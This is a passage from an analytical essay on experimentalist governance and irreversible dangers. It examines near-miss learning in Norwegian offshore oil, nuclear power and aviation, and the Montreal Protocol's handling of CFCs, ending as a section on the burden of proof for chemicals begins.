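De Burca and colleagues offer four conditions for experimentalist governance to thrive between states, as hypotheses for further research. The first is that governments cannot write a comprehensive set of rules and monitor compliance with it. The second is that disagreement over basic principles does not paralyse them. The third is that campaign groups, firms and other bodies outside government take part, since officials see only some of the problems. The fourth is that somebody can threaten key actors with a penalty default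 if they are unwilling to cooperate.

The 2013 article gives examples of failure in both directions. Officials of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank were convinced they knew how to reduce poverty, so when they asked poor countries to draw up their own strategies, the countries took part only as a formality. At the International Labour Organization, employers' associations and trade unions held vetoes and agreed on little, and reforms that might have produced an experimentalist regime failed.

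The doubts about irreversible mistakes mentioned earlier belong to the second condition, which lists "high and irreversible" costs, conflict over who gets what, and the lack of a working penalty default, joined by "and". Read literally, this rules out only cases with all three, so irreversibility alone does not exclude a case. The choice of the ozone treaty as a model supports the literal reading, because damage to the ozone layer lasts for decades but the treaty had trade sanctions behind it.

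One could also read the three as separate obstacles, each of which makes success less likely. The 2013 article doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't mention irreversibility. Its condition is instead that the issue must not be one of "high politics", which also combines several features: governments control the decisions directly, the uncertainty comes from what rival states will do, and errors do great damage. The example is nuclear weapons during the Cold War, which the superpowers handled through detailed, monitored treaties.

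The literal reading makes better sense of how conflict, a missing penalty and irreversibility work together. The first two cause delay, and irreversibility can make that delay impossible to recover from. When two states quarrel over who should pay to clean a river and nobody can put pressure on them, they lose some years and then carry on. If the same quarrel delays a measure against an irreversible danger, they may lose their only chance to act. A regime with little conflict and a working penalty might therefore handle an irreversible danger.

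None of the four conditions concerns time, though. Even if a danger met them all, with governments lacking answers, broad agreement on the aim, active campaigners and a credible threat, it could still do its damage before the first review.

### The critics of 2012

In 2012 the journal *Regulation & Governance* published a symposium on Sabel and Zeitlin's book about experimentalist governance in the EU. Sandra Eckert and Tanja Börzel introduced the symposium, having brought together political scientists and lawyers to discuss what the concept added, and Sabel and Zeitlin responded at the end. Some of the criticism bears on irreversible danger, though that was not the symposium's subject.

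Börzel (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?*, asked whether the idea was distinct from existing concepts, how common the practice was, what effect it had and whether it made the EU more democratic. In *Governance Approaches to European Integration* (2018), she writes more bluntly that EU governance relies heavily on hierarchy or on its shadow, meaning the power of a higher authority to impose a decision if talks fail. The Commission and the European Central Bank can make some binding decisions without the member states' consent. If Börzel is right, we can infer little from the EU's successes about sovereign states or rival companies with no such authority above them.

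Before the symposium, Sabel and Zeitlin had denied that experimentalism is rule-making in the shadow of hierarchy, arguing that a penalty default is only a clumsy threat. Later work gives them some support. In *Architecture and policymaking* (2017), a study of EU energy regulation, Rangoni found that people use the same procedures in a more experimentalist or more hierarchical way depending on how uncertain they are and how dispersed power is in practice. According to the programme of a 2024 ECPR panel on his later book, practical and political pressures influenced this choice more than the distribution of legal power did.

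However, the distinction matters less for irreversible dangers than for electricity. A crude ban can stop a harm as well as a well-designed rule can, but somebody must have the power to impose it. Börzel's criticism therefore strengthens the third premise, even if Sabel and Zeitlin are right about why parties usually cooperate.

Verdun (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the European Union*, found the approach illuminating where EU institutions lack clear powers and member states won't accept a unified policy. In such cases the alternative may be no common policy at all, which would hardly bring earlier action. Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, objected that judging what the approach does for democracy requires paying more attention to elected representatives. His point has more force when a mistake is permanent, because voting out the people who made it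 cannot reverse it.

### Six conditions

The objections succeed only in certain circumstances, which can be restated as six requirements for an experimentalist regime to manage a danger that calls for action before proof.

| Condition | What it requires | Premise it answers | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signals | The danger produces precursors or other warning signs, and the people who see them report them. | Revision follows reported results (1) | Learning from near misses: offshore oil, nuclear power and aviation |
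| Bounded trials | Limits on a trial's size, place or duration also limit the worst harm it can do. | The first clear result may be the disaster (2) | Who must prove a chemical safe, and how long it takes |
| Timely revision | The regime's response time is shorter than the time from the first signal to the last chance to act. | The result may come after the last chance to act (2) | Who must prove a chemical safe, and how long it takes |
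| Advance default | A protective measure that somebody has already adopted takes effect unless the parties agree on something better. | The penalty default needs political will (3) | Binding cuts before proof: the ozone treaty |
| Independent errors | The local units don't all rely on the same data, methods or assumptions, so that one can notice what another has missed. | Many units decide, and all may miss the danger (4) | When all regulators share the same mistake: bank capital rules |
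| Full coverage | The protective measures bind every unit that could cause the harm alone. | The least careful unit can cause the harm (4) | Cooperation on climate when the danger point is unknown |

Bounded trials can partly make up for missing warning signs. If no trial can do irreparable damage, the regime can learn from a harm after it happens, as Wildavsky wanted. But this also requires full coverage, because every unit must respect the limits. Where nobody can bound the trials, the regime has to rely on warning signs and be able to act on them in time.

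## Learning from near misses: offshore oil, nuclear power and aviation

Industries in which one accident can kill hundreds of people need to learn from less serious events first. They study precursors, which are small failures or near misses with the same causes as a possible disaster. A gas leak on an oil platform is a precursor if the same mistake could have released enough gas to blow up the platform.

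### A search for hazards and a system for reporting failures

*Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) argues that firms traditionally knew their own risks and had reasons to hide them, so the regulator's task was to get the information out of them, but that today neither the firms nor the regulator may know what needs to be done. Many firms now assemble products from parts that independent suppliers keep improving, and the combination can be dangerous. For example, a new airbag supplied to General Motors worked as intended, but faulty ignition switches turned it off just as cars crashed.

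Sabel and colleagues' answer has two parts. First, before starting an operation, a firm has to search for hazards and submit a plan. The plan sets out the risks, how the firm will reduce them, which tests will show whether the measures work, and how the firm will record the results. Britain adopted this part for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Companies there have to submit a "safety case" for each installation and update it every five years.

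The second part is incident reporting, which exists because every plan misses something. It has four steps:

1. Firms register failures that could be precursors.
2. Investigators trace each failure to its root cause and correct it.
3. Someone alerts everyone else who might have the same problem.
4. Firms protect their current operations and change the design requirements for the next generation of equipment.

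The effect of planning without reporting tends to fade. Massachusetts and 13 other states made firms write plans for reducing toxic pollution. The economist Lori Bennear found that releases fell by 30%, but only for the first six years after a state passed its law.

### Nuclear plants and airlines

In American nuclear power, as Sabel and colleagues described it in 2015, a plant must first meet demanding licensing requirements. Once it is running, its operator reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission every potentially dangerous event, such as unexpected wear or an interruption in generating power. The commission evaluates the report and alerts all operators to the same or similar hazards. Peers then review how each plant responded. If a pipe corrodes unusually fast at one plant, the others can inspect theirs before any of them breaks. The country has few types of reactor, almost all of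 which date from before 1974, so a fault in one is likely to matter to others.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that disasters are inevitable in complex, closely linked systems, and that alarms and backups make matters worse by adding complexity. Sabel and colleagues reply that nuclear power, Perrow's main example, has proved remarkably safe. They attribute the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 to a failure to design for a tsunami, not to the complexity of the plant. That may answer Perrow, but it also shows a limit of incident reporting, because reports of faults such as worn valves can't be used to predict the height of a tsunami.

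Airline crew members sometimes depart from standard procedures in ways that neither senior managers nor the regulator could observe, and they have little reason to report it. In 1997, after a series of accidents, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the US airlines set up the Aviation Safety Action Program. Employees who report their own departures from procedure can count on lenient treatment. A committee with one representative each from the airline, the FAA and the employee's union agrees on a correction. If they cannot agree, the FAA's representative decides. A separate team at the airline combines the reports with internal audits to look for alarming patterns and decide which to tackle first. The FAA also uses the reports to monitor the airline.

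The regulator punishes less in return for information it could not otherwise get. This partly addresses the worry that people who see a near miss will not report it.

### Norway's good reputation

On 27 March 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating rig that housed oil workers, capsized in the North Sea, killing 123 of the 212 people on board, according to NewsinEnglish.no's *No further probes of oil rig capsize*. Until then, Norwegian officials had prescribed structures and equipment in detail and checked them one by one. The Norwegian government's *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry* explains that after the disaster they moved to rules that state the result a company must achieve and let the company choose the method, either by following an industry standard or by showing that its own solution meets the requirement.

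Havtil, the regulator formerly called the Petroleum Safety Authority, does not recommend solutions, because companies might then stop looking for better ones. It issues mobile rigs an "acknowledgement of compliance" rather than a formal approval. Operators remain liable for damage even if they followed the guidelines.

By 2015 there had been no rig disaster in Norwegian waters for 35 years, and foreign experts widely regarded the regulator as a world leader. Around 2000, unions thought offshore safety was getting worse and companies said it had never been better, so the authorities developed an annual index that both could accept. Vinnem (2025), who helped develop the method, describes it in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*. The regulator counts precursors such as gas leaks, ships on a collision course and structural damage. It weights each one by the number of deaths expected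 from that kind of event on that type of installation, so a leak with a 1% chance of killing 50 people would count as 0.5. It then adds up the results and divides by the hours worked. The number of precursors fell from around 100 a year just after 2000 to just under 40 from 2013.

### Snorre A and Gullfaks C

During the same years the state-controlled oil company Statoil, now Equinor, twice came close to disaster. On 28 November 2004 gas escaped from a well on the Snorre A platform and bubbled up through the sea beneath it, at one point nearly reaching an explosive concentration. The crew took almost half a day to stop it by pumping heavy drilling mud into the well. According to Meland's *Code red*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, investigators found that staff had not followed the company's own rules, that risk assessments were flawed and that managers were too little involved.

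On 19 May 2010 gas flowed onto the drill floor of another platform, Gullfaks C, from a well with a hole in its casing, the steel pipe that lines the well. The company evacuated 89 people while 140 stayed, and the crew took nearly two months to secure the well. Earlier warnings included gas entering the well in December 2009 and again on 30 April, and a rise in pressure between 10 and 18 May that nobody noticed. Meland reports that production staff had measured pressures around the well without telling the drilling team.

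According to the BBC's *'Chance' saved Norway's Statoil well from blast*, the regulator concluded that "only chance" had averted a blowout below the seabed or an explosion. It found 40 breaches of the rules. One of its officials, quoted in Offshore Energy's *Norway*, thought Statoil could probably have avoided the incident if it had learnt from earlier mistakes. The regulator was also slow, opening its own inquiry only in November, after Statoil had presented a report. Another serious gas leak occurred in December, on Gullfaks B.

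Sabel and colleagues call the failures at Snorre A and Gullfaks C "strikingly similar". In both cases information did not reach the people who needed it, whether inside the company or between the company and its suppliers. The research institute IRIS, which studied Statoil on the regulator's orders, concluded more generally that the direct causes of incidents vary but the underlying ones are often the same. An engineer who compared only the two wells might have thought that few lessons from one applied to the other.

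### What the regulator got wrong

Sabel and colleagues blame the regulator's methods as well as the company. The regulator dealt with the big operators one at a time and did little to help firms learn from each other. Meanwhile, drilling contractors and specialist suppliers had taken over much of the work. An operator under pressure to fix a problem quickly often couldn't, because it did not control everyone involved. After Snorre A, the regulator's intermittent demands apparently led to a series of flawed reforms that caused confusion and new risks.

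The regulator also relied heavily on calculations that companies made before work began. These combine the known failure rates of parts to estimate how often a whole installation will fail. It is hard to decide which past cases are comparable. The Gulf of Mexico had about 50,000 offshore wells, but only 41 had the high temperature and pressure of Macondo, the well whose blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in April 2010. One blowout is a rate of 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 41, depending on the comparison, a more than thousandfold difference.

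Failure rates of parts also leave out human error. An industry study of 33 Norwegian gas and oil leaks between 2008 and 2012 attributed 60% to manual work and 20% to equipment. Most of the errors in manual work happened during preparation, for example when someone used an out-of-date drawing.

Unions and employers, who discuss safety with the regulator in a joint forum, tended to focus on personal safety. They argued for years about lifeboats and fire hoses, which are important but do not prevent blowouts. Low injury rates can be misleading. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, American investigators found that the refinery's very low injury rate had given the company a false picture of how safe the process was.

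By 2015 the industry association had begun to fill the gap with working groups that analysed leaks and well incidents and published cases for others to learn from. But participation was voluntary. Some companies kept their managers away or decided at the last moment how much to disclose, and nobody had to act on a report. Sabel and colleagues think the regulator could have made reporting and responding compulsory by reinterpreting duties that firms already had.

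### The case for the Norwegian system

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the regulator, argue that systematic learning from incidents has contributed significantly to the long-term fall in risk. They cite a 2013 expert report that judged the regime robust despite major technological change and recommended keeping its flexible rules. Sabel and colleagues cite the same report when discussing the regime's apparent failure to learn. But even Lootz and colleagues say that counts of precursors do not provide enough information about possible surprises and rare catastrophes.

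*Dialogue in asymmetrical power relations* (Forseth and Rosness, 2018) offers a more qualified defence, based on interviews with 105 people. Researchers conducted most of these interviews for the same expert committee. The regulator seldom fines anyone and prefers to talk, but companies know that it can order changes or halt their work, and that it publishes its findings. A company that fails to improve therefore risks its reputation as a serious operator. Officials at the responsible ministry were "impressed, but a little worried". Norway's state auditors, Riksrevisjonen, found in *Investigation of the PSA's follow-up of health, safety and environment* that supervision had limited effect in the cases they examined, though the regulator generally followed up incidents well.

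The improvement has also largely stopped. Havtil counted 34 near misses that could have become major accidents in 2025, and the number has been stable since 2013. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in a year. Vinnem suspects that the fall in oil prices after 2013 and the cost-cutting that followed explain much of the standstill, but says nobody has established the connection.

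### A near miss in 2025

On 23 September 2025 the rig Deepsea Bollsta was plugging an old well on Equinor's Troll field with 114 people on board. The crew had to cut the steel casing 160 metres below the seabed. Any gas behind it would reach the rig before anyone could close the blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed that seals the well. The safe method was to close the valves before cutting, but the planners left them open because measurements had shown only liquid behind the casing. When the crew cut through, about 930 kilograms of gas came up. It did not ignite, and one person had minor injuries.

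Equinor's *Well Control Incident Troll Q-21* (2026) explains the error. The measuring tool distinguishes gas from liquid by how the material behind the casing responds to sound. The technicians calibrated it on a stretch of the well where they assumed there was liquid but there was actually gas. The readings were outside the range for liquid, so they followed the supplier's procedure and switched off a correction factor. This brought the readings into the expected range and made gas look like liquid, in effect adjusting the tool to fit the assumption it was supposed to check.

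Staff told Havtil that nobody had found gas behind this casing on earlier Troll wells. But Equinor's investigators found a similar incident in the company's records, at well P-24 on the same field. A large volume of gas had been trapped there behind casing of the same size, even though measurements had confirmed that the barriers were good enough. The planners had not used this warning.

Equinor and Havtil also disagree about how close the incident came to a major accident. Equinor's analysts put the chance of ignition at about 1.3% in the room where most of the danger lay, and its investigators judged ignition unlikely even under slightly different circumstances. Havtil thinks gas may have reached a neighbouring room with possible ignition sources and no gas detector, and it says the incident could have become a major accident. The industry's guidelines grade well incidents by the danger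 of a full blowout, and this gas came from a limited pocket, so the event was "non-classified". Equinor's investigators recommended that the company consider proposing a change to the guidelines. Havtil ordered Equinor to review how it manages risk in such work by 17 September 2026.

### What a small failure must do to be a warning

Small failures help prevent a disaster only if they occur before it and share its cause, and if someone notices them and reports them to people who can act. At Gullfaks, nobody noticed the rising pressure in time, and the people who had taken readings did not pass them on. At Texas City, people saw and reported injuries, but the injuries had little to do with the cause of the explosion.

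Because a failure has to meet all four conditions, the losses at each stage multiply. Suppose an industry has on average 30 small failures for every disaster. People see half of them and report half of those, and a third of the reported ones share the disaster's cause. That leaves 2.5 useful warnings per disaster. If warnings and disasters occur at random, the chance that the disaster comes before any useful warning is 1 in 3.5, or about 29%. If people reported everything they saw, there would be five useful warnings and the chance would fall to 1 in 6, or about 17%. If none of the small failures shared the disaster's cause, more reporting would not help.

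Even when a warning is useful, the organization still has to respond to it. The Snorre A incident met all four requirements for a useful warning, and Statoil had five and a half years to learn from it before the Gullfaks incident.

The shared cause is the hardest requirement to check, because a report describes an event, not what that event has in common with an accident that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a company has 20 depots that store liquefied gas in steel tanks. Its staff report every leak, and nearly all the leaks come from worn seals. Over ten years the company replaces the seals, and leaks fall from 60 a year to two. The managers conclude that the depots have become very safe and cut back on inspections.

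But the steel in the tanks turns brittle in extreme cold and can then split without leaking first. Each depot has a 1 in 500 chance every year of a night that cold. If the depots are far enough apart for these chances to be independent, the chance that at least one tank bursts within ten years is about 33%. It was just as high when there were 60 leaks a year, because the leak record accurately reflects the condition of the seals but not of the steel.

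Better reporting would not have revealed the danger, because there was nothing to report. The company could still have found it by cooling a sample of the steel and testing when it broke. Such a test belongs to the other part of Sabel and colleagues' scheme, the search for hazards before work begins.

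## Binding cuts before proof: the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had passed every test that industry normally ran. Chemists invented them in the 1930s, and manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and many other products because they are stable, non-toxic and don't burn. No factory leak could have revealed the harm, which happened some thirty miles up. Richard Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators of the ozone treaty, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that nobody had considered effects at that height.

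Stratospheric ozone absorbs UV-B, the ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA and can cause cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFCs before scientists had proved that these chemicals destroy ozone. Advocates of experimentalist governance regard the treaty as their best case, and it is also a natural test of the advance default.

### Thirteen years from hypothesis to treaty

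In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying emissions from NASA rockets, proposed that chlorine could set off a chain reaction in the stratosphere, which holds most of the atmosphere's ozone, and destroy ozone for decades. They thought the stratosphere contained very little chlorine. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a source. CFCs do not break down lower in the atmosphere, so they drift slowly upwards until strong radiation splits off their chlorine.

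| Date | State of the evidence | What governments decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A hypothesis about the chemistry, no measured loss | Nothing |
| From 1978 | Computer models whose predictions keep changing | The United States, Sweden, Norway and Canada ban CFCs in most spray cans |
| March 1985 | Still no measured loss | The Vienna Convention commits its parties to research and sharing data, with no cuts |
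| May 1985 | British scientists report that spring ozone over Antarctica is about 40% below its 1960s level | Talks on cuts begin in late 1986 |
| September 1987 | Nobody has established the cause of the Antarctic loss | The Montreal Protocol commits its parties to halve CFCs by 1998 |
| March 1988 | An international panel attributes the Antarctic loss to CFCs and halons, and finds small losses over the northern hemisphere | The treaty takes effect in January 1989 |
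| June 1990 | Scientists conclude that halving CFCs is not enough for ozone to recover | The parties agree in London to phase out CFCs by 2000 |
| November 1992 | New measurements show larger losses than the models had predicted | In Copenhagen, rich countries bring their own deadline forward to 1996 |
| October 2016 | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses, are adding to global warming | In Kigali, the parties agree to reduce HFCs too |

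The warning from Antarctica was nearly missed. The British team hesitated to publish its measurements of ozone loss because they seemed unbelievable. American and Japanese satellites had recorded the same loss, but their programmers had set the software to reject readings far below what the models predicted, much as the technicians on the Troll field adjusted their tool until it gave the expected answer.

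The warning also came late. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to 2 without any visible effect, and then spring ozone collapsed. Benedick puts the concentration in the early 1970s at about 2. CFCs last for decades, and some for more than a century, so it was probably too late, or nearly too late, to prevent the hole when Molina and Rowland published. In the model simulations in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, ozone in the upper stratosphere was already falling detectably between 1950 and 1964.

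Some damage was therefore unavoidable, but governments could still limit it, since every further tonne of CFCs added more. That makes ozone an easier case than a danger that does all its harm at once.

### What the negotiators lacked in September 1987

When governments signed the treaty on 16 September 1987, according to Benedick, much of the evidence was missing:

- Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes.
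- At existing emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years.
- Nobody had found a rise in UV-B at ground level, and the measurements that existed showed a fall.
- Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly, because it didn't fit the models and might have had natural causes.

Negotiators did have a plausible chemical mechanism, long-lived chemicals, rising emissions and an alarming ozone hole that nobody could explain. This did not persuade everyone, and the main opponent, the European Community, relied largely on data from a few producers, whose executives often sat on official delegations. The Americans once came across official Community instructions on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

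Governments signed the ozone treaty only months before scientists had proof that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Tuck (2017), in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on*, recalls that a research plane first flew south from Chile to investigate the hole on 17 August 1987, a month before the signing. Scientists announced preliminary results about two weeks after the signing. The US Senate approved the treaty on 14 March 1988, and the international panel published its report attributing the hole to CFCs the next day. The first binding limit, a freeze on CFCs, began in mid-1989, so governments committed themselves before proof but did not have to limit CFCs until more than a year after it.

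Signing early still helped. When the proof arrived, the parties already had a treaty with dates and a procedure for changing them, and they agreed on a full phase-out 27 months later. The original talks took about nine months, and another fifteen passed before the treaty took effect, so governments that began talking only in March 1988 might have lost a year or two. But with proof, they might have agreed on deeper cuts immediately, so the gain is hard to estimate.

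### How the treaty works

The first schedule covered five CFCs, along with three halons used mainly in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had to hold their CFC use at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level from 1993 and 50% below it from 1998. In a 2020 essay for the magazine *Boston Review*, Sabel and Victor point out that the parties did not agree on the size of the risk, on when firms could find substitutes, or even on whether 50% was the right figure.

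The target was a provisional goal in the experimentalist sense and also an advance default, because the cuts would take effect even if the parties met every year and agreed on nothing. Anyone who thought the cuts unworkable therefore had to persuade the others, whereas before 1987 producers could avoid cuts by waiting.

Every four years, expert panels review the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. The executive summary of the 2026 science review is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, a page by the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA. NOAA's timetable starts with a discussion paper in 2024. The review could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June 2026, so a discovery made in July would have to wait for the next edition. The parties can shorten the wait by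 asking the panels for a separate report.

Governments can act on a review faster when they tighten limits on a chemical already on the list than when they add a new one. They can tighten limits through an adjustment, which they try to adopt by consensus and can otherwise pass by a two-thirds majority vote. An adjustment binds every party without any parliament having to ratify it. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The list has grown from eight chemicals to more than 90. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO 2025).

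Technical options committees do most of the detailed work. Each covers a group of similar uses, such as solvents, foams or refrigerants. To prevent producers from capturing the committees, the parties limit formal membership to users, regulators and standards bodies, though producers join the working groups. These groups visit factories that have stopped using a chemical, look for ways to reduce leaks, run pilot projects with substitutes and report on progress. De Burca and colleagues note that the treaty's architects had at most a vague idea of this system.

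The parties also agreed to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty, starting with a ban on importing CFCs from them in 1990. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay the controls for ten years. In 1990 rich countries set up the Multilateral Fund, which has paid essentially all the costs of compliance in developing countries. To receive money, a government must have a national office for the work, a regulatory framework and a plan for each sector. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reported that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, almost half of it left over from earlier years.

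### How asthma inhalers changed

Many asthma patients depended on inhalers that used CFCs to propel medicine into their lungs. Rich countries were due to stop producing CFCs at the start of 1996, and a patient without a working inhaler can die.

A government could request an essential-use exemption if the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and had no acceptable substitute. Each request covered a stated quantity for stated years. The committee in charge consulted doctors, drug companies and device makers, country by country, about which substitutes were safe and effective and how long patients would need to switch.

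Meanwhile, companies developed inhalers with other propellants, and the first reached patients in the mid-1990s. Once a range of these was available, the committees gave the industry notice that CFC inhalers would be withdrawn. Firms that had invested early in the alternatives were ready for the new market, while the others risked exclusion from it. The United States ended sales of CFC inhalers for salbutamol, a very common asthma medicine, at the end of 2008, thirteen years after the general deadline.

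This case has every step of the experimentalist cycle, including a change to the original deadline based on what participants learned. The order of the steps also mattered, because the ban came first and the exemption had to be renewed, so a company that did nothing would eventually lose its product. If the ban had been due only after the committee found a substitute for every patient, companies selling the old inhalers would have had a reason not to find one.

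The new propellants were mostly HFCs, which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment is now pushing manufacturers to change propellants again.

### What has happened to the ozone layer

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's count. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

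The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to long-term recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and covered 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributed the difference to the weather and said long-term recovery was still on track.

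To estimate what the treaty achieved, scientists have to simulate a world without it. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances would have kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The result depends on that growth rate and on governments doing nothing even after they had seen the losses, which is unlikely. It is therefore better evidence of how bad the danger was than of how much the 1987 treaty added to what governments would have done anyway. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*, argue that the treaty also delayed climate tipping points, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases.

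Some damage also comes from sources the parties do not control. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* includes a simulation in which rapid growth in launches reduces ozone outside the polar regions by 0.29%. Ozone there has been recovering at about 0.3% per decade, so the launches would cancel roughly ten years of recovery.

### An exemption that nobody ended

In 2006, scientists expected chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere to return to their 1980 level in 2049. By 2022, they expected this in 2066. Part of the 17-year change comes from better estimates of how long the chemicals last, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. Much of the rest comes from unexpected emissions, most of them lawful.

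Some of these emissions come from old refrigerators and foam. Others come from feedstocks, chemicals that factories convert into something else. The parties exempted feedstocks from the limits because the technical panel had estimated in the 1990s that well-run plants lost only 0.5% of what they produced and that feedstock production would decline.

Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, compared reported production with the amounts of these gases in the air and with industry data. They estimate typical losses at 3.6%, about seven times the old figure. Feedstock use also rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, partly because manufacturers need ozone-depleting chemicals to make substitutes for other harmful gases. If losses continue at this rate, ozone recovery over the middle latitudes will be delayed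 by another seven years, from 2066 to 2073.

Each inhaler exemption ended after a stated period unless a government made its case again, but the feedstock exemption had no end date, so nobody had to defend it. Governments reported feedstock production every year, and in 1990 the parties urged one another to limit the emissions, but the exemption remained even after the assumptions behind it proved wrong. A default set in advance protects people only if the protective option takes effect when nobody acts.

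The best-known breach concerned CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. In 2018 scientists at NOAA and elsewhere reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Other researchers used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. By 2019 emissions had fallen back. Checking governments' reports could not have revealed the production, because nobody had declared it. The first effective response came about six years after emissions began to rise, which was fast enough for a harm that builds up over decades but would be far too slow for one that arrives within months.

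Such checks need measuring stations. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reported WMO's warning in September 2026 that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. Two months later the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, mainly in the Global South, but could not agree on issues such as the arrangements for host countries. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade.

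### Why it worked

Sabel and Victor attribute the treaty's success mainly to the committees, which tried out substitutes sector by sector and turned what worked into rules for everyone. Other scholars point to the circumstances of the case, which could make it a poor model for harder problems.

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States acted out of self-interest. It accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, and its officials expected the health benefits of the treaty to far exceed the costs. It would have gained even if it had cut alone, and many countries did act on their own. Self-interest explains why the United States pressed for a treaty, but not why poorer countries joined. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

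The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on enforcement. He also stresses leakage, the risk that production banned in one country moves to another. Trade limits can deal with both. Suppose each of ten similar countries saves 5 by staying outside the treaty and using CFCs, but loses 1 in trade for every member. With three members, an outsider saves 5 and loses 3, so it stays out. With seven, it loses 7 and does better to join. Once enough countries are in, the treaty is self-enforcing, because no member gains by leaving. Members also have a reason to apply the trade limits, which protect their firms from cheaper CFC products made elsewhere.

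In this example, somebody still has to get membership above five. The drafters dealt with this by making the treaty take effect only when at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. The trade limits do not explain everything. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had created the Multilateral Fund, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the threat of exclusion.

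The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni, replying to Sabel and Victor in *Boston Review*, thinks the main explanation for the ozone treaty is that a few manufacturers made CFCs and the big ones could earn more from the substitutes. She compares the $2.2 billion value of CFC production in 1987 with the oil and gas industry's revenue of $2.5 trillion in 2019. Sabel and Victor mention the profits from substitutes only in a parenthesis. In their account, DuPont, the most visible producer, broke with the other producers because most of its income came from other chemicals and its reputation was at stake.

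In March 1988, days after the panel attributed the damage to CFCs, DuPont announced that it would stop making them. So the proof mattered as well as the profits. The treaty also helped make substitutes profitable, because firms could count on a market for them once the old chemicals had an end date. But Battistoni's point holds for the harder cases. Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a crop fumigant, in 2005. American strawberry growers, who had no comparably cheap alternative, kept exemptions for more than a decade.

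The committees' learning best explains how the parties turned a general commitment into the removal of thousands of particular uses without leaving patients short of medicine. It explains the decisive change of goal less well, because atmospheric scientists, not users testing substitutes, showed that a 50% cut was too small.

### What the parties fixed and what they left open

The parties set binding rules centrally on which chemicals to control, how much each country could produce and use, and by when. These rules also limited trade, required countries to report production, imports and exports every year, and governed exemptions.

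Governments could choose their own methods, such as taxes, permits or outright bans, and decide which uses to end first. Developing countries wrote their own plans, sector by sector, and firms chose and tested the substitutes. The secretariat pooled the information but had little power to give orders. A 2007 study found that it employed only six to eight programme officers.

Central limits made local freedom safe by bounding the harm that any local trial could do. A firm that chose a poor substitute lost money, and a government that chose a poor policy had to find its cuts elsewhere, but neither could lawfully use more CFCs than the ceiling allowed. Feedstocks had no ceiling, so the freedom to choose methods there also allowed emissions without a limit.

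The experimentalist cycle did not produce the first ceiling, though. Governments negotiated it after thirteen years of argument, under pressure from the largest user of CFCs, which stood to gain from making the cuts even if no other country did.

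## Who must prove a chemical safe, and how long it takes

The ozone treaty began with eight chemicals and a theory of how they damaged the ozone layer. Regulators of ordinary industrial chemicals must deal with tens of thousands and know little about most of them. They therefore need a rule for how to treat a chemical while nobody knows whether it is harmful, and they need to act quickly once someone raises a concern.

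### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries it, so the accused goes free if the prosecution can't prove guilt. An untested chemical stays on sale if the authorities have to prove that it is harmful, but stays off the market if the maker has to prove that it is safe.

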